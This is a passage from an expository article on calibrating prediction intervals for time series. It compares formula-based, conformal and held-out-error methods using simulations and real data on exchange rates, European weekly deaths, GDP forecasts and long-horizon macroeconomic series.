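| Colorado River flow | 8.9 | 19.2 | 6.2 | 80.3% | 11% narrower |
| New York electricity demand | 8.0 | 15.4 | 5.7 | 80.0% | 11% wider |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 8.0 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 78.9% | the same |

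Even perfect intervals with independent hits would typically be 4 points away from 80 percent coverage over 100 forecasts, so the corrected intervals are close to the best possible result. Adaptive conformal inference had overall coverage within a point of 80 percent on all four series, but its local coverage was less stable than that of the unadjusted intervals. It used a step of 0.005, which makes it react very slowly. Cho and Matteson report that even the best of several other steps did not consistently come close to the volatility correction.

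The correction loses the guarantee for arbitrary series and relies on volatility persisting from one period to the next. It is also weaker at long horizons, because GARCH forecasts return towards average volatility. In the numerical example, s² is 2.6 one step ahead but only 1.8 eight steps ahead. For bike rentals 9 to 16 steps ahead, the corrected intervals for Chronos covered 84.8 percent of outcomes, and at the 95 percent level the method lost much of its advantage at long horizons. The correction seems the better choice for 80 percent intervals a few steps ahead when volatility is visibly clustered.

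### Several horizons and late feedback

A forecaster who issues a twelve-month-ahead interval each month, and adjusts the width based on past misses, has to wait a year to learn whether an interval missed and issues eleven more in the meantime. Wang and Girolimetto note that adaptive conformal inference has no established long-run guarantee when used this way.

Wang and Hyndman restore one with a method called AcMCP, which treats each horizon and each end of the interval separately. It sets the distance from the point forecast to that end by adding three terms:

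- a running threshold, which rises after a miss at that end and falls slightly after a hit;
- a correction that grows sharply if misses have accumulated far beyond, or far below, the target;
- a prediction of the next h-step error.

The second term guarantees that, at each end of the interval, the average miss rate over n forecasts differs from its target by at most h/n, which accounts for the delay, plus an amount that shrinks as n grows. For twelve-month forecasts over ten years, the delay alone adds 10 percentage points to the bound at each end, although the actual gap may be far smaller.

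The third term uses the dependence between errors. It averages two predictions of the h-step error, one from a moving-average model of past h-step errors and one from a regression on the shorter-horizon errors of the same forecast. Those shorter-horizon errors are also in the future, so the method predicts them first. If the point forecasts used all the available information, their errors would be unpredictable and this term could only add noise, so any benefit has to come from the imperfections of real forecasts.

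Wang and Hyndman tested AcMCP on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Its intervals were on average 19 percent narrower three days ahead and 22 percent narrower seven days ahead than those of a version that predicts each horizon's errors separately, with similar or slightly better coverage. They were also narrower than those of a version with no error prediction, mainly at the longer horizons.

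The results for monthly spending in cafés and restaurants were more mixed. The comparison was with adaptive conformal inference, which had an unfair advantage because its step size was chosen on the test data. Six months ahead, both methods covered about 91 percent, but AcMCP's intervals were 32 percent wider on average. Nine months ahead, AcMCP covered 89.8 percent and the adaptive method 86.1 percent, but AcMCP's intervals were 24 percent wider. AcMCP's lowest coverage over any five-year period at that horizon was 86.7 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for the adaptive method. A user who cares about the worst periods might well accept the wider intervals.

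### The pyconformal tests

Some methods for time series have guarantees that hold only in the limit, and only under assumptions about the dependence. EnbPI uses out-of-bag errors from models fitted to bootstrap samples, and updates those errors as new outcomes arrive. SPCI predicts the range of the next error from the most recent ones. In simulations with strongly autocorrelated errors and a 90 percent target, Manokhin found that EnbPI covered 89 percent of outcomes, which is very close to the target. SPCI covered 85 percent, so it missed 15 percent of outcomes when a user would expect 10, even though it was designed to exploit this kind of dependence.

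Manokhin also tested plain calibration on three real series: daily births in the United States, the daily flow of the Saugeen River, and hourly electricity demand in Victoria. The statsforecast library made simple forecasts from 1,500 successive dates, up to 7 days ahead for the daily series and 24 hours ahead for the hourly one. The library's own 90 percent intervals used either 2 past errors per horizon (the default) or 10. The alternative kept the same point forecasts but set the half-width at each horizon by applying the rank rule of split conformal prediction to all the errors known by that date.

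| Series | 2 errors | 10 errors | All known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US births | 61.1% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Saugeen River | 66.0% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Victoria electricity | 64.7% | 82.4% | 90.8% |

A 90 percent interval needs at least nine errors, so the default could not have worked. Ten errors are enough in principle, but the library interpolates to a value just above the second largest error instead of using the largest, which the rule requires. The dependence between errors did much less harm here than these two mistakes. With only the last 200 errors at each horizon, coverage was still between 88.4 and 89.6 percent.

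AcMCP without its error prediction also came within one percentage point of 90 percent coverage on these series, but its median widths were 1.6 to 3 times those of plain calibration. Three series are too few to show which method is better, and plain calibration isn't guaranteed to keep its coverage after a large change in the process. Still, the results suggest trying plain calibration first, with enough errors and the right rank, and switching to an adaptive method if recent coverage drifts away from the target.

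### Bands for a whole path

Each of these intervals is for a single future value. A company that must stay within its credit limit in every month of next year needs a band that contains the whole path of its cash balance. If misses are independent, twelve 80 percent intervals all contain the actual values only 6.9 percent of the time, as in the first section's example.

The classical fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 20 percent chance of a miss equally among the 12 months. Each interval then has a nominal coverage of 1 − 0.2/12, or 98.3 percent, and with normal errors it is 1.87 times as wide as an 80 percent interval. If each interval achieves its nominal coverage, the band contains the whole path at least 80 percent of the time. If the misses were independent, it would do so 82 percent of the time, so the band would be only slightly wider than necessary. But errors along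 a path usually move together, so a narrower band would usually be enough.

English, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2024), in *JANET*, calibrate the band directly on past paths:

1. For each past path, divide the absolute error at each step by the typical size of errors at that step.
2. Keep only the largest of these ratios.
3. Sort the largest ratios from all the paths and choose the cut-off with the usual rank rule.
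4. Multiply the cut-off by the typical error at each step to get that step's half-width.

Suppose the coat shop's typical errors are 2, 4 and 6 coats at one, two and three months, and one past forecast missed by 3, 2 and 12. The ratios of miss to typical error are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, so this path contributes its largest ratio, 2. If the 80 percent cut-off over all past paths is 2.2, the half-widths are 2.2 times the typical errors, or 4.4, 8.8 and 13.2 coats. A new path stays inside the band exactly when its largest ratio is no more than 2.2, so calibration again uses a single number per case. Without the scaling, the large errors at three months would set the width for the first month too.

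When there are many independent series, each supplying one path, the ranking argument gives the full guarantee. With a single series, English and colleagues create more paths by repeatedly moving the first block of the calibration data to the end. Coverage is then only approximate, and the proof requires the forecasts to be nearly as good as the best possible ones.

They tested the band on the growth of US gross domestic product, forecasting four quarters ahead with an ARIMA model and a target of 80 percent. It contained the whole path in 79 percent of cases. The Bonferroni band did so in 83 percent, a bootstrap band in 78 percent, and a Scheffé band, which assumes normal errors, in 63 percent. The bootstrap took 13 times as long to compute. The 100 test cases overlap heavily because they come from sliding a window along one series. Even with 100 independent cases, the standard error would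 be 4 points, which is too large to rank the first three methods. If the overlapping cases carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the standard error is 8 points, and the Scheffé band's coverage is about two standard errors below the target.

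## Comparisons where the true process is known

A real series has only one future, so a forecaster can see whether an interval contained the outcome but not how likely it was to contain it. Researchers who generate a series can continue it a thousand times from the same last observation and count how many continuations fall inside the interval. They also know whether the forecasting model is right, so they can change one assumption at a time.

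Lee and Scholtes tested intervals based on held-out errors in 1,000 simulation runs. In each run, they generated 120 observations from a known process, built 80 percent intervals for up to ten steps ahead, and drew 1,000 continuations to measure the coverage. They compared three main types of interval: formula intervals; normal held-out intervals, based on the mean and standard deviation of past errors at each horizon; and sorted held-out intervals, whose ends came directly from the sorted errors. The held-out errors came from models fitted to windows of 30 observations.

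### When the model is right

The table gives the average coverage for an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.85 when the forecaster also fits an AR(1) model. In the mixture, about one shock in ten is far larger than the rest.

| Shocks | Steps ahead | Formula | Normal held-out | Sorted held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Normal | 10 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 73.0% |
| Exponential | 1 | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
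| Exponential | 10 | 76.1% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Mixture | 1 | 89.7% | 88.0% | 76.7% |
| Mixture | 10 | 77.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% |

Calibration gains almost nothing when the shocks are normal. *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package, reports a similar result for simulated data. At a nominal 90 percent, normal intervals covered 90.7 percent of outcomes, split conformal intervals 89.9 percent and bootstrap intervals 89.8 percent.

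With exponential shocks, the formula's one-step-ahead intervals contain the outcome too often because the long tail inflates the standard deviation. Intervals based on held-out errors have the same problem if they assume the errors are normal, and only taking the limits from the sorted errors removes it. Ten steps ahead, the shape of the shocks matters much less, and all three types of interval contain the outcome too rarely.

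Average coverage is about the same for the formula and for sorted errors, but the formula is much more reliable. The standard errors that Lee and Scholtes report imply that, with normal shocks, one-step coverage varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for the formula and 6.6 for sorted errors. Ten steps ahead, the standard deviations were 7 and 16 points. A forecaster who has the right model should therefore prefer the formula.

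The formula's ten-step intervals are too narrow partly because estimated autoregressive coefficients tend to be too low in short series. If the true coefficient is 0.85 and the estimate is 0.80, the ten-step interval is 11 percent too narrow.

Held-out errors have a different problem, which is easiest to calculate for a random walk. Because ten-step errors overlap, the 81 in each run measure the average error only about as precisely as eight independent ones would. The normal held-out interval uses this average to set its center. The error in this average adds about an eighth to the variance of new outcomes around the center, while the variance measured around the same average is about an eighth too small. Together, these effects lower coverage of an 80 percent interval to about 74 percent, and noise in the estimated standard deviation lowers it a little more. A forecaster who is confident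 that the forecasts are unbiased can avoid much of this loss by centering the interval on the forecast and measuring the errors' spread around zero.

### When the model is wrong

Lee and Scholtes then had the forecaster use seven faulty models, with normally distributed shocks in every case. The ARMA(1,1) process in the table combines an autoregression with a moving average of shocks. Each cell gives coverage one step ahead, then ten steps ahead.

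| True process | Forecasting model | Formula | Normal held-out | Sorted held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | AR(3) | 78.1%, 74.3% | 79.1%, 75.3% | 77.7%, 73.8% |
| AR(3) | AR(1) | 78.5%, 78.0% | 79.4%, 77.5% | 78.1%, 76.4% |
| AR(1) | Random walk | 79.6%, 91.6% | 79.7%, 76.8% | 78.2%, 76.3% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 78.3%, 67.5% | 78.8%, 72.8% | 77.5%, 71.2% |
| ARMA(1,1) | Average of recent values | 78.1%, 74.4% | 83.9%, 75.9% | 82.9%, 75.2% |
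| ARMA(1,1) | Exponential smoothing | 79.2%, 89.0% | 79.9%, 78.7% | 78.6%, 77.8% |
| AR(1) | AR(1) plus a constant bias | 59.5%, 68.7% | 79.3%, 74.7% | 78.2%, 74.1% |

The random walk formula fails on the stationary series because it assumes that the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon. At ten steps this implies a standard deviation of 3.3, but the forecast errors have a standard deviation of only 2.4 because the series keeps returning to its mean. The interval is therefore 37 percent too wide at ten steps, although it is almost exactly right at one step. Held-out errors at ten steps show the smaller spread directly.

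In the opposite case, where the series is a random walk and the forecaster fits an AR(1), calibration recovers less than half of the lost coverage. A random walk isn't stationary, so Lee and Scholtes's theorem doesn't apply.

The biased model adds a constant equal to one standard deviation of the shocks to every forecast. The formula sets the interval's width from residuals that don't include this constant, so its one-step coverage drops to about 60 percent, as normal theory predicts. The held-out errors include the constant, so shifting the interval by their average moves it back. At longer horizons the bias reduces the formula's coverage less because the other errors are larger.

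Lee and Scholtes also report coverage at three and five steps ahead. Across all 28 combinations of experiment and horizon, coverage ranges from 59.5 to 91.6 percent for the formula, 72.8 to 83.9 percent for the normal held-out interval, and 71.2 to 82.9 percent for the sorted one. The average distance from the 80 percent target is 5.6 points for the formula (4.2 without the biased model), 2.4 for the normal held-out interval, and 3.4 for the sorted one. Calibration prevents the largest errors in coverage, but the held-out intervals still cover too little at ten steps ahead in every experiment, by between 1 and 9 points.

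Longer series brought the coverage of intervals calibrated on held-out errors closer to 80 percent, but they didn't improve the coverage of the formula's intervals when the model was wrong. The results for 95 percent intervals were similar, but calibration had a smaller advantage.

### How often a forecaster would pick the wrong model

Lee and Scholtes applied common model selection methods to 1,000 simulated series of 120 observations to see whether the methods were likely to choose the wrong model. The Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, chose the correct number of lags for 72 percent of the AR(1) series and 53 percent of the AR(3) series.

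These errors do little harm to the intervals. Fitting an AR(3) to the AR(1) series changed the formula's coverage by less than a percentage point at both one and ten steps. The choice between a stationary model and a random walk matters much more. On the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.85, the Dickey–Fuller test, the usual test for this choice, failed to reject a random walk about 70 percent of the time. If the forecaster then fits a random walk, the formula intervals cover 91.6 percent of outcomes at ten steps.

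### Totals over several periods

A shop that waits three weeks for a delivery needs a range for its total sales over those weeks. Textbooks often multiply the one-step error variance by the number of periods, which is right if demand varies independently around a known mean. For an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and a shock variance of 1, this gives a variance of 3 for three periods. Adding the variances of the one-, two- and three-step errors gives 4.7. But the first shock affects all three weeks and the second affects two, so the errors tend to have the same sign. The correct variance is

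(1 + 0.8 + 0.64)² + (1 + 0.8)² + 1² = 10.2.

Even though the forecaster knows the process exactly, an interval meant to cover the total 80 percent of the time covers it 51 percent of the time when calculated from the textbook variance and 61 percent when calculated from the sum of the separate variances.

Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, compared these two shortcuts with the variance of past errors in the total. In an inventory simulation with known demand processes, this variance gave better results for the share of order cycles without a shortage. This is a good case for calibration even when the model is right, because past errors in the total already include the dependence between weeks. A forecaster could also derive the correct formula, but Saoud and colleagues point out that most demand processes have no convenient one.

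### Intervals from a pretrained model

Another large simulation compared automatic formulas with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google Research released in August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that Google trained it on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points and that it can forecast a new series without further training. The model gives nine percentiles at each step, from the 10th to the 90th, so its widest prediction interval is 80 percent.

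The model learned these widths during pretraining. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) classes TimesFM among models that predict percentiles directly and are usually trained by minimizing the pinball loss, a penalty for percentile forecasts. The losses for the 10th and 90th percentiles add up to a tenth of the interval score of an 80 percent interval, so pretraining favors widths that score well across the training series. When the model forecasts a new series, it takes the history as input, but nobody adjusts the width by checking its past intervals against the outcomes in that series. Good coverage from TimesFM-3 is therefore not evidence for calibrating on held-out errors.

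Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). Each method forecast the next 12 values. The formula-based methods included AutoARIMA and AutoETS, which automatically choose an ARIMA model and an exponential smoothing model, respectively. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from one season earlier, and the combination averages the percentiles of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA.

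For 80 percent intervals, the table gives the average coverage over the 36 combinations and the average distance between coverage and 80 percent. Its last two columns come from a second run, in which the researchers regenerated the series and forecast 48 steps ahead. They report no average coverage for three methods in the main run.

| Method | Coverage | Distance from 80% | Second run, steps 1–12 | Second run, steps 25–48 |
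|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 81.4% | 4.7 points | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| AutoARIMA | 79.4% | 6.6 | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Combination | – | 8.9 | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| AutoETS | 79.0% | 10.1 | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Theta | – | 12.7 | 73.1% | 76.8% |
| Seasonal naive | – | 14.4 | 80.5% | 75.3% |

With 200 series per combination, even perfect intervals would be up to about 2 points from the target on average. The distances in the table are much larger, although several of the averages are close to 80 percent. The seasonal naive method averaged 80.5 percent over the first 12 steps of the second run, but it had the largest average distance from the target in the main run.

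TimesFM-3 also made large errors that its average coverage doesn't show, with coverage ranging from 58.3 to 92.1 percent across the 36 combinations. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that five earlier pretrained models tended not to be systematically over- or underconfident. That finding describes average behavior, so a user with one series could still get intervals that are much too narrow.

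The next table shows where the errors occurred. Each cell gives coverage, then the interval score scaled by each series' past variation (lower is better). Both are averaged over the four lengths.

| Process | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | AutoETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 81.7%, 6.1 | 77.7%, 6.4 | 85.2%, 7.7 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 81.7%, 6.9 | 76.6%, 7.0 | 87.4%, 9.1 |
| ARIMA with a trend | 70.4%, 21.2 | 70.6%, 22.0 | 61.8%, 22.1 |
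| Seasonal ARIMA | 84.6%, 5.7 | 75.6%, 5.7 | 66.1%, 11.0 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 81.8%, 4.0 | 72.4%, 4.3 | 68.6%, 6.5 |
| Break in the level | 85.9%, 4.6 | 98.6%, 7.5 | 98.7%, 7.2 |
| Growth that levels off | 84.5%, 4.6 | 83.3%, 5.2 | 76.5%, 5.9 |
| Intermittent demand | 81.8%, 3.5 | 83.6%, 4.4 | 84.3%, 4.5 |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | 80.7%, 5.7 | 76.0%, 5.8 | 82.5%, 7.1 |

AutoETS covered only 68.6 percent of outcomes for series that an exponential smoothing model had generated. With 24 monthly observations, or two seasonal cycles, neither AutoETS nor AutoARIMA ever selected a seasonal model for these series. A formula for the right family of models is of little use if the series is too short to identify the right model within it. Forecast accuracy also depends on the software. On the seasonal ARIMA series with 96 observations, the study's AutoETS program had more than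 twice the average point forecast error of a standard R version.

Ebrahim and colleagues came closest to calibrating on the series itself when they forecast intermittent demand, where about 70 percent of the values are zero. They took the nine percentiles directly from each series' past values. At every length, these percentiles had a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3's and a clearly lower loss than those from the normal formulas, which gave some probability to negative sales. The demand was independent over time, which is the easiest case for this method.

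### A jump in the level

In the level-break series, the level jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise 70 percent of the way through the history. The forecasts start after the jump, so they test how well each method recovers from it. Every formula-based method covered between 97 and 100 percent of outcomes. TimesFM-3 covered 83 to 89 percent with intervals about half as wide, and it had the best interval score at every length.

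The formulas treat the jump as ordinary noise. Suppose the one-step errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 1 and the jump adds a single error of 10. With 96 observations, the average squared error rises from 1 to about 2, and the intervals become about 40 percent wider. With 24 observations, the average squared error rises to about 5, and the intervals more than double. The jump can also lead the program to choose a model in which shocks have lasting effects, which widens the intervals further at longer horizons.

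Ebrahim and colleagues did not test intervals from sorted held-out errors on these series. Such intervals should do well one step ahead, because a single large error barely moves an 80 percent cut-off. But at twelve steps ahead, every forecast made in the 12 periods before the jump misses it. If the calibration set has 60 absolute errors and these 12 are the largest, the cut-off under the rank rule is the 49th smallest error, which is the smallest of the 12. The half-width would then be close to the size of the jump, so sorting alone would not solve the problem.

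### What generated data can and can't show

Generating new series ensures that a pretrained model hasn't memorized the answers, which is a serious concern with public data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a survey that found only about 6 percent of 401 datasets used to test such models had never appeared in any model's training data. However, TimesFM-3 may still have learned the same type of process in training, because Google trained it partly on synthetic series.

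The averages also depend on which processes the researchers include. Without the level-break series, AutoARIMA's average coverage falls from 79.4 to 77.0 percent, because excess coverage on those series had offset shortfalls on others. The results also depend on when a break occurs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) puts a permanent shift at the first test observation and uses a forecaster that doesn't adapt, so its simulation tests how quickly calibration reacts to new errors. In the TimesFM-3 study, the history given to the methods already included some observations from after the break.

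A simulation can measure how much a fault reduces coverage, but not how often real series have that fault. Ebrahim and colleagues compared their simulated series with 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, using measures such as the strength of trend and seasonality. The nine processes resembled 48.5 percent of the real series, and a version with randomly drawn parameters resembled 75.8 percent. Even close resemblance did little to predict which method would do better. For each real series, they used the ten most similar simulated ones to predict the accuracy of TimesFM-3's point forecasts relative to AutoARIMA's, and the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06.

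On the M4 series, TimesFM-3's 80 percent intervals covered 76.5 percent of outcomes, compared with 80.1 percent for the combination. On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83.8 percent of outcomes and AutoARIMA's covered 91.3 percent.

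## Comparisons on real forecasts

A real series gives only one outcome per forecast, so researchers need many series or a long history to measure coverage. The benchmark in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, January 2026) used more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and from industries such as fashion, restaurants and electronics. An automatic ARIMA program forecast each series up to 12 months ahead. Sabashvili then compared 90 percent intervals from the normal formula with seven kinds of calibrated interval. The simplest kind, plain calibration, sorts the absolute held-out errors separately at each horizon.

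| Method | Average coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | At least 90% | Best |
| Normal formula | At least 90% | Second |
| Adaptive conformal inference | At least 90% | Third |
| AcMCP | At least 90% | Significantly worse than the top three |
| Errors pooled across series | At least 90% | Significantly worse than the top three |
| The statsforecast library's own calibration | Below 90% | Not in the top three |
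| EnbPI | Below 90% | Not in the top three |
| SPCI | Below 90%, the lowest | Not in the top three |

The formula and plain calibration both reached the target coverage, and plain calibration had the better interval score. Its lead was probably small, because the first round of tests showed no significant difference among the top three methods and the order became clear only after Sabashvili added more series. The comparison also used average ranks, so it didn't measure how far apart the scores were.

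Differences in software may explain part of the lead. Sabashvili took the formula's intervals from the statsforecast library and the plain and adaptive ones from the forecast library. If the two libraries' ARIMA programs sometimes choose different models, the methods differ in their point forecasts as well as their interval widths.

The formula's good coverage doesn't prove that its assumptions were right. With the exponential errors used earlier, a 90 percent interval based on the normal distribution covers 93 percent of outcomes. Skewed or heavy-tailed sales could therefore have raised coverage enough to offset a shortfall caused by estimated parameters or a wrong model.

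Two of the poor results have simple explanations. Sabashvili kept statsforecast's default of two errors per horizon, which Manokhin had found to be far too few for a 90 percent interval. The pooled method's intervals were meant to contain all 12 months of a path at once, so each had a nominal coverage of 99.2 percent. With normal errors, such an interval is 60 percent wider than a 90 percent interval, and its interval score at the 90 percent level is 29 percent worse.

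### Exchange rates and the choice of model

Lee and Scholtes chose real exchange rates, for which economists disagree about the right model. A real exchange rate compares the price of the same basket of goods in two countries. If the prices tend to equalize, the rate should return to a stable mean, and an AR(1) is a reasonable model. But some economists find that shocks to the rate never fade, which makes it a random walk.

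The two models can forecast almost equally well and still give intervals of very different widths. If the AR(1) coefficient is 0.95, for example, the random walk's ten-month interval is 23 percent wider than the AR(1)'s. If the rate actually follows a random walk, that AR(1)'s nominal 80 percent interval covers about 70 percent of outcomes ten months ahead.

Lee and Scholtes used nine monthly exchange rates against the dollar, starting in 1974 and ending in 1998 or 2010. They set the width of each interval from the previous 120 months, then moved forward a month and repeated the process, which gave 183 or 317 forecasts at each horizon. The table shows the coverage of 80 percent intervals for one-month-ahead forecasts from an AR(1) model.

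| Method | Average of nine currencies | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 80.2% | 76% | 83% |
| Normal held-out | 82.2% | 78% | 84% |
| Sorted held-out | 82.1% | 76% | 84% |
| Percentiles of the last 120 values | 59.0% | 38% | 68% |

Calibration on held-out errors did not help at this horizon. The coverage rates in the first three rows are all within two standard errors of 80 percent. The last method did badly because it takes its limits from past values of the series instead of from forecast errors, and a wandering exchange rate often leaves its recent range.

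At longer horizons, the formula's coverage depended heavily on the model and varied between countries, and the AR(1) intervals could be much too narrow. Intervals set from held-out errors had similar coverage with either model. It also made little difference whether Lee and Scholtes sorted the errors or assumed they were normal, so the main problem was how the formula's width grew with the horizon. Calibration had a smaller advantage at the 95 percent level.

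The evidence at ten months is weaker than 317 forecasts would suggest, because only about 32 of them don't overlap. That gives a standard error of 7 points for a coverage of 80 percent. Movements in the dollar also affect all nine rates at once, so the rates aren't independent evidence. The difference in coverage between the methods is more reliable than the coverage of either one, because both were tested on the same outcomes. Lee and Scholtes report no interval scores, so their results don't show whether the steadier coverage was worth any extra width.

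### Weekly deaths and the seasons

In the winter of 2022–23, deaths in Germany were about 10 percent above the expected number, and journalists asked demographers whether that was unusual. Duerst and Schöley (2024) addressed this question in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, using weekly data from 23 European countries. They fitted a model with a trend and a seasonal curve to five years of deaths, forecast the next two years, and repeated this for later periods.

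All the intervals had the same point forecasts and a nominal coverage of 95 percent. The formula used a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary more than they would by pure chance. Its spread, as a percentage of the forecast, was about the same all year. The two calibrated methods used errors from five earlier test periods for each country, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast deaths. One took percentiles of these errors directly. The other fitted them with a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided version of the normal, whose spread and skewness changed smoothly with the week of the year.

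The table gives coverage, then the interval score, on later data that Duerst and Schöley did not use for fitting or calibration. They calculated the scores on a log scale so that large countries would not dominate the average.

| Period | Negative binomial formula | Skew-normal errors | Percentiles of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 93%, 0.365 | 91%, 0.346 | 86%, 0.398 |
| December to February | 85%, 0.553 | 89%, 0.467 | 86%, 0.534 |
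| March to May | 91%, 0.376 | 89%, 0.369 | 82%, 0.437 |
| June to August | 95%, 0.287 | 91%, 0.310 | 86%, 0.363 |
| September to November | 99%, 0.248 | 94%, 0.241 | 91%, 0.260 |

The formula had the best coverage over the whole year, but only because errors in different seasons offset each other. Its intervals missed 15 percent of outcomes in winter, three times as many as they should have, and only 1 percent in autumn. Winter deaths are hard to predict because the severity of flu varies so much from year to year. Most autumns have no comparable source of variation, so the same percentage width is too narrow in winter and too wide in autumn.

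The skew-normal method widened the intervals in winter, which lowered the winter score by 16 percent. Its advantage for the full year came entirely from winter. In spring and autumn its scores were only 2 to 3 percent better than the formula's, and in summer the formula was 7 percent better. Heat waves make some summers hard to predict too, but the formula's constant width happened to give exactly the right coverage in summer.

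Taking percentiles of the past errors directly did worst, although the skew-normal method used the same errors. Duerst and Schöley suspect overfitting. Five test periods of two years supply only about ten errors for each calendar week, but the rank rule requires at least 39 to set the two ends of a 95 percent interval separately. The skew-normal method can also use errors from neighboring weeks because it assumes that the spread changes smoothly.

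The choice of interval affects how many deaths count as alarming. With the formula, an excess of 8 to 12 percent in a week would fall outside the 95 percent interval in most countries, in any season. With the skew-normal intervals, the threshold rises to as much as 16 percent in the less predictable seasons, and higher still in small populations such as Luxembourg's. In France, the estimated chance of an excess of at least 10 percent under ordinary conditions reaches 20 percent in a winter week and is close to zero in spring. In Germany, a single winter week 10 percent above the forecast was not unusual. A whole winter at that level would be more unusual, because the errors of separate weeks partly cancel out in a total.

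The seasonal pattern has a clear cause, but the exact scores are uncertain because the test data contain only a few winters and a severe flu season can affect many of the 23 countries at once.

### Economic forecasts with few past errors

Economists often forecast growth for a calendar year and revise the forecast as the year approaches and passes. Krüger and Plett (2024) calibrated intervals for such forecasts in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*. Their German data contain 1,307 forecasts of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for the years 1991 to 2022, made by ten institutions. The forecasts have 525 horizons, measured in weeks before the end of the target year, so each horizon has only about 2.5 errors on average, while an 80 percent interval whose ends are set separately needs at least nine.

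Krüger and Plett therefore used the errors at all horizons together, with assumptions about how they change. In the normal version, the standard deviation at horizon h is

θ₁ / (1 + e^(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃)).

This S-shaped curve levels off at θ₁ for distant horizons and reaches half that value at θ₂ weeks, while θ₃ controls how gradually it rises. The shape suits annual growth because a forecaster knows little more 80 weeks ahead than two years ahead, and most of the year's data are already in by the last ten weeks.

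The symmetric version uses neither the curve nor the normal distribution. It assumes only that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely and that absolute errors tend to grow with the horizon. The flexible version also allows lopsided errors and makes a weaker assumption about how errors grow. A fourth method averages the limits from the other three.

The table gives coverage, average width in percentage points, and the interval score for 80 percent intervals. The US data cover 1981 to 2022 and come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The last row uses the average probabilities that economists in the survey gave for different outcomes.

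| Method | German GDP | US GDP | US inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, S-shaped curve | 79.1%, 2.71, 5.81 | 76.6%, 2.30, 4.11 | 78.4%, 1.30, 2.65 |
| Symmetric | 79.3%, 2.85, 5.92 | 79.1%, 2.38, 4.06 | 78.8%, 1.33, 2.67 |
| Flexible | 78.4%, 2.97, 6.35 | 75.3%, 2.08, 4.10 | 72.2%, 1.13, 2.77 |
| Average of the three | 81.5%, 2.84, 5.94 | 76.9%, 2.26, 4.07 | 78.4%, 1.25, 2.66 |
| Forecasters' own probabilities | – | 85.9%, 2.97, 4.48 | 85.9%, 2.25, 3.35 |

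The stronger assumptions helped in two of the three datasets. The flexible version's score was 9 percent worse than the normal version's for German GDP and 5 percent worse for US inflation. The two scores were practically equal for US GDP. The flexible version also had the worst scores in simulations that imitated the German data.

Past errors were a better guide than the economists' own probabilities, which gave intervals that were too wide, especially close to the end of the year. The average of the three methods scored 9 percent better for US GDP and 21 percent better for inflation. When Krüger and Plett tested each horizon separately, the improvement was significant only at short horizons.

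The fitted intervals narrow quickly as the end of the target year approaches. For a German forecast made in mid-September, the symmetric interval has a half-width of 0.34 percentage points for the current year and 2.01 for the next. News reports often print the two forecasts side by side as if they were equally reliable.

These tests are somewhat easier than real forecasting because, for each target year, Krüger and Plett set the widths from all the other years, including later ones. The German errors also come from only 32 outcomes, and in some years all ten institutions were too optimistic or all ten were too pessimistic. With 32 independent years, the standard error of an 80 percent coverage rate is 7 percentage points, so the coverage rates are too imprecise to rank the methods by. The comparison does not include an analytic interval because the institutions' forecasts don't come from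 a known model.

### Ten to fifty years ahead

Even pooling can't provide enough past errors at horizons of decades. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested intervals for the average value of a series over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. The data were 136 annual series, most of them about 150 years long, from up to 18 countries. They included GDP growth, inflation, interest rates and exchange rates.

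All the intervals came from models and had a nominal coverage of 68 percent. One model treated the years as independent, another was an AR(1), and a third was a random walk. Lunsford and West corrected the AR(1) coefficient because estimates of it tend to be too low in short samples. The table gives the median coverage across series, then the median width and interval score at ten years relative to the model with independent years.

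| Series | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably stationary | Independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probably stationary | AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 54% | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| Probably stationary | Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 6.64 | 3.15 |
| Probably not stationary | Independent years | 13% | 9% | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probably not stationary | AR(1) | 55% | 40% | 31% | 2.18 | 0.54 |
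| Probably not stationary | Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% | 2.91 | 0.52 |

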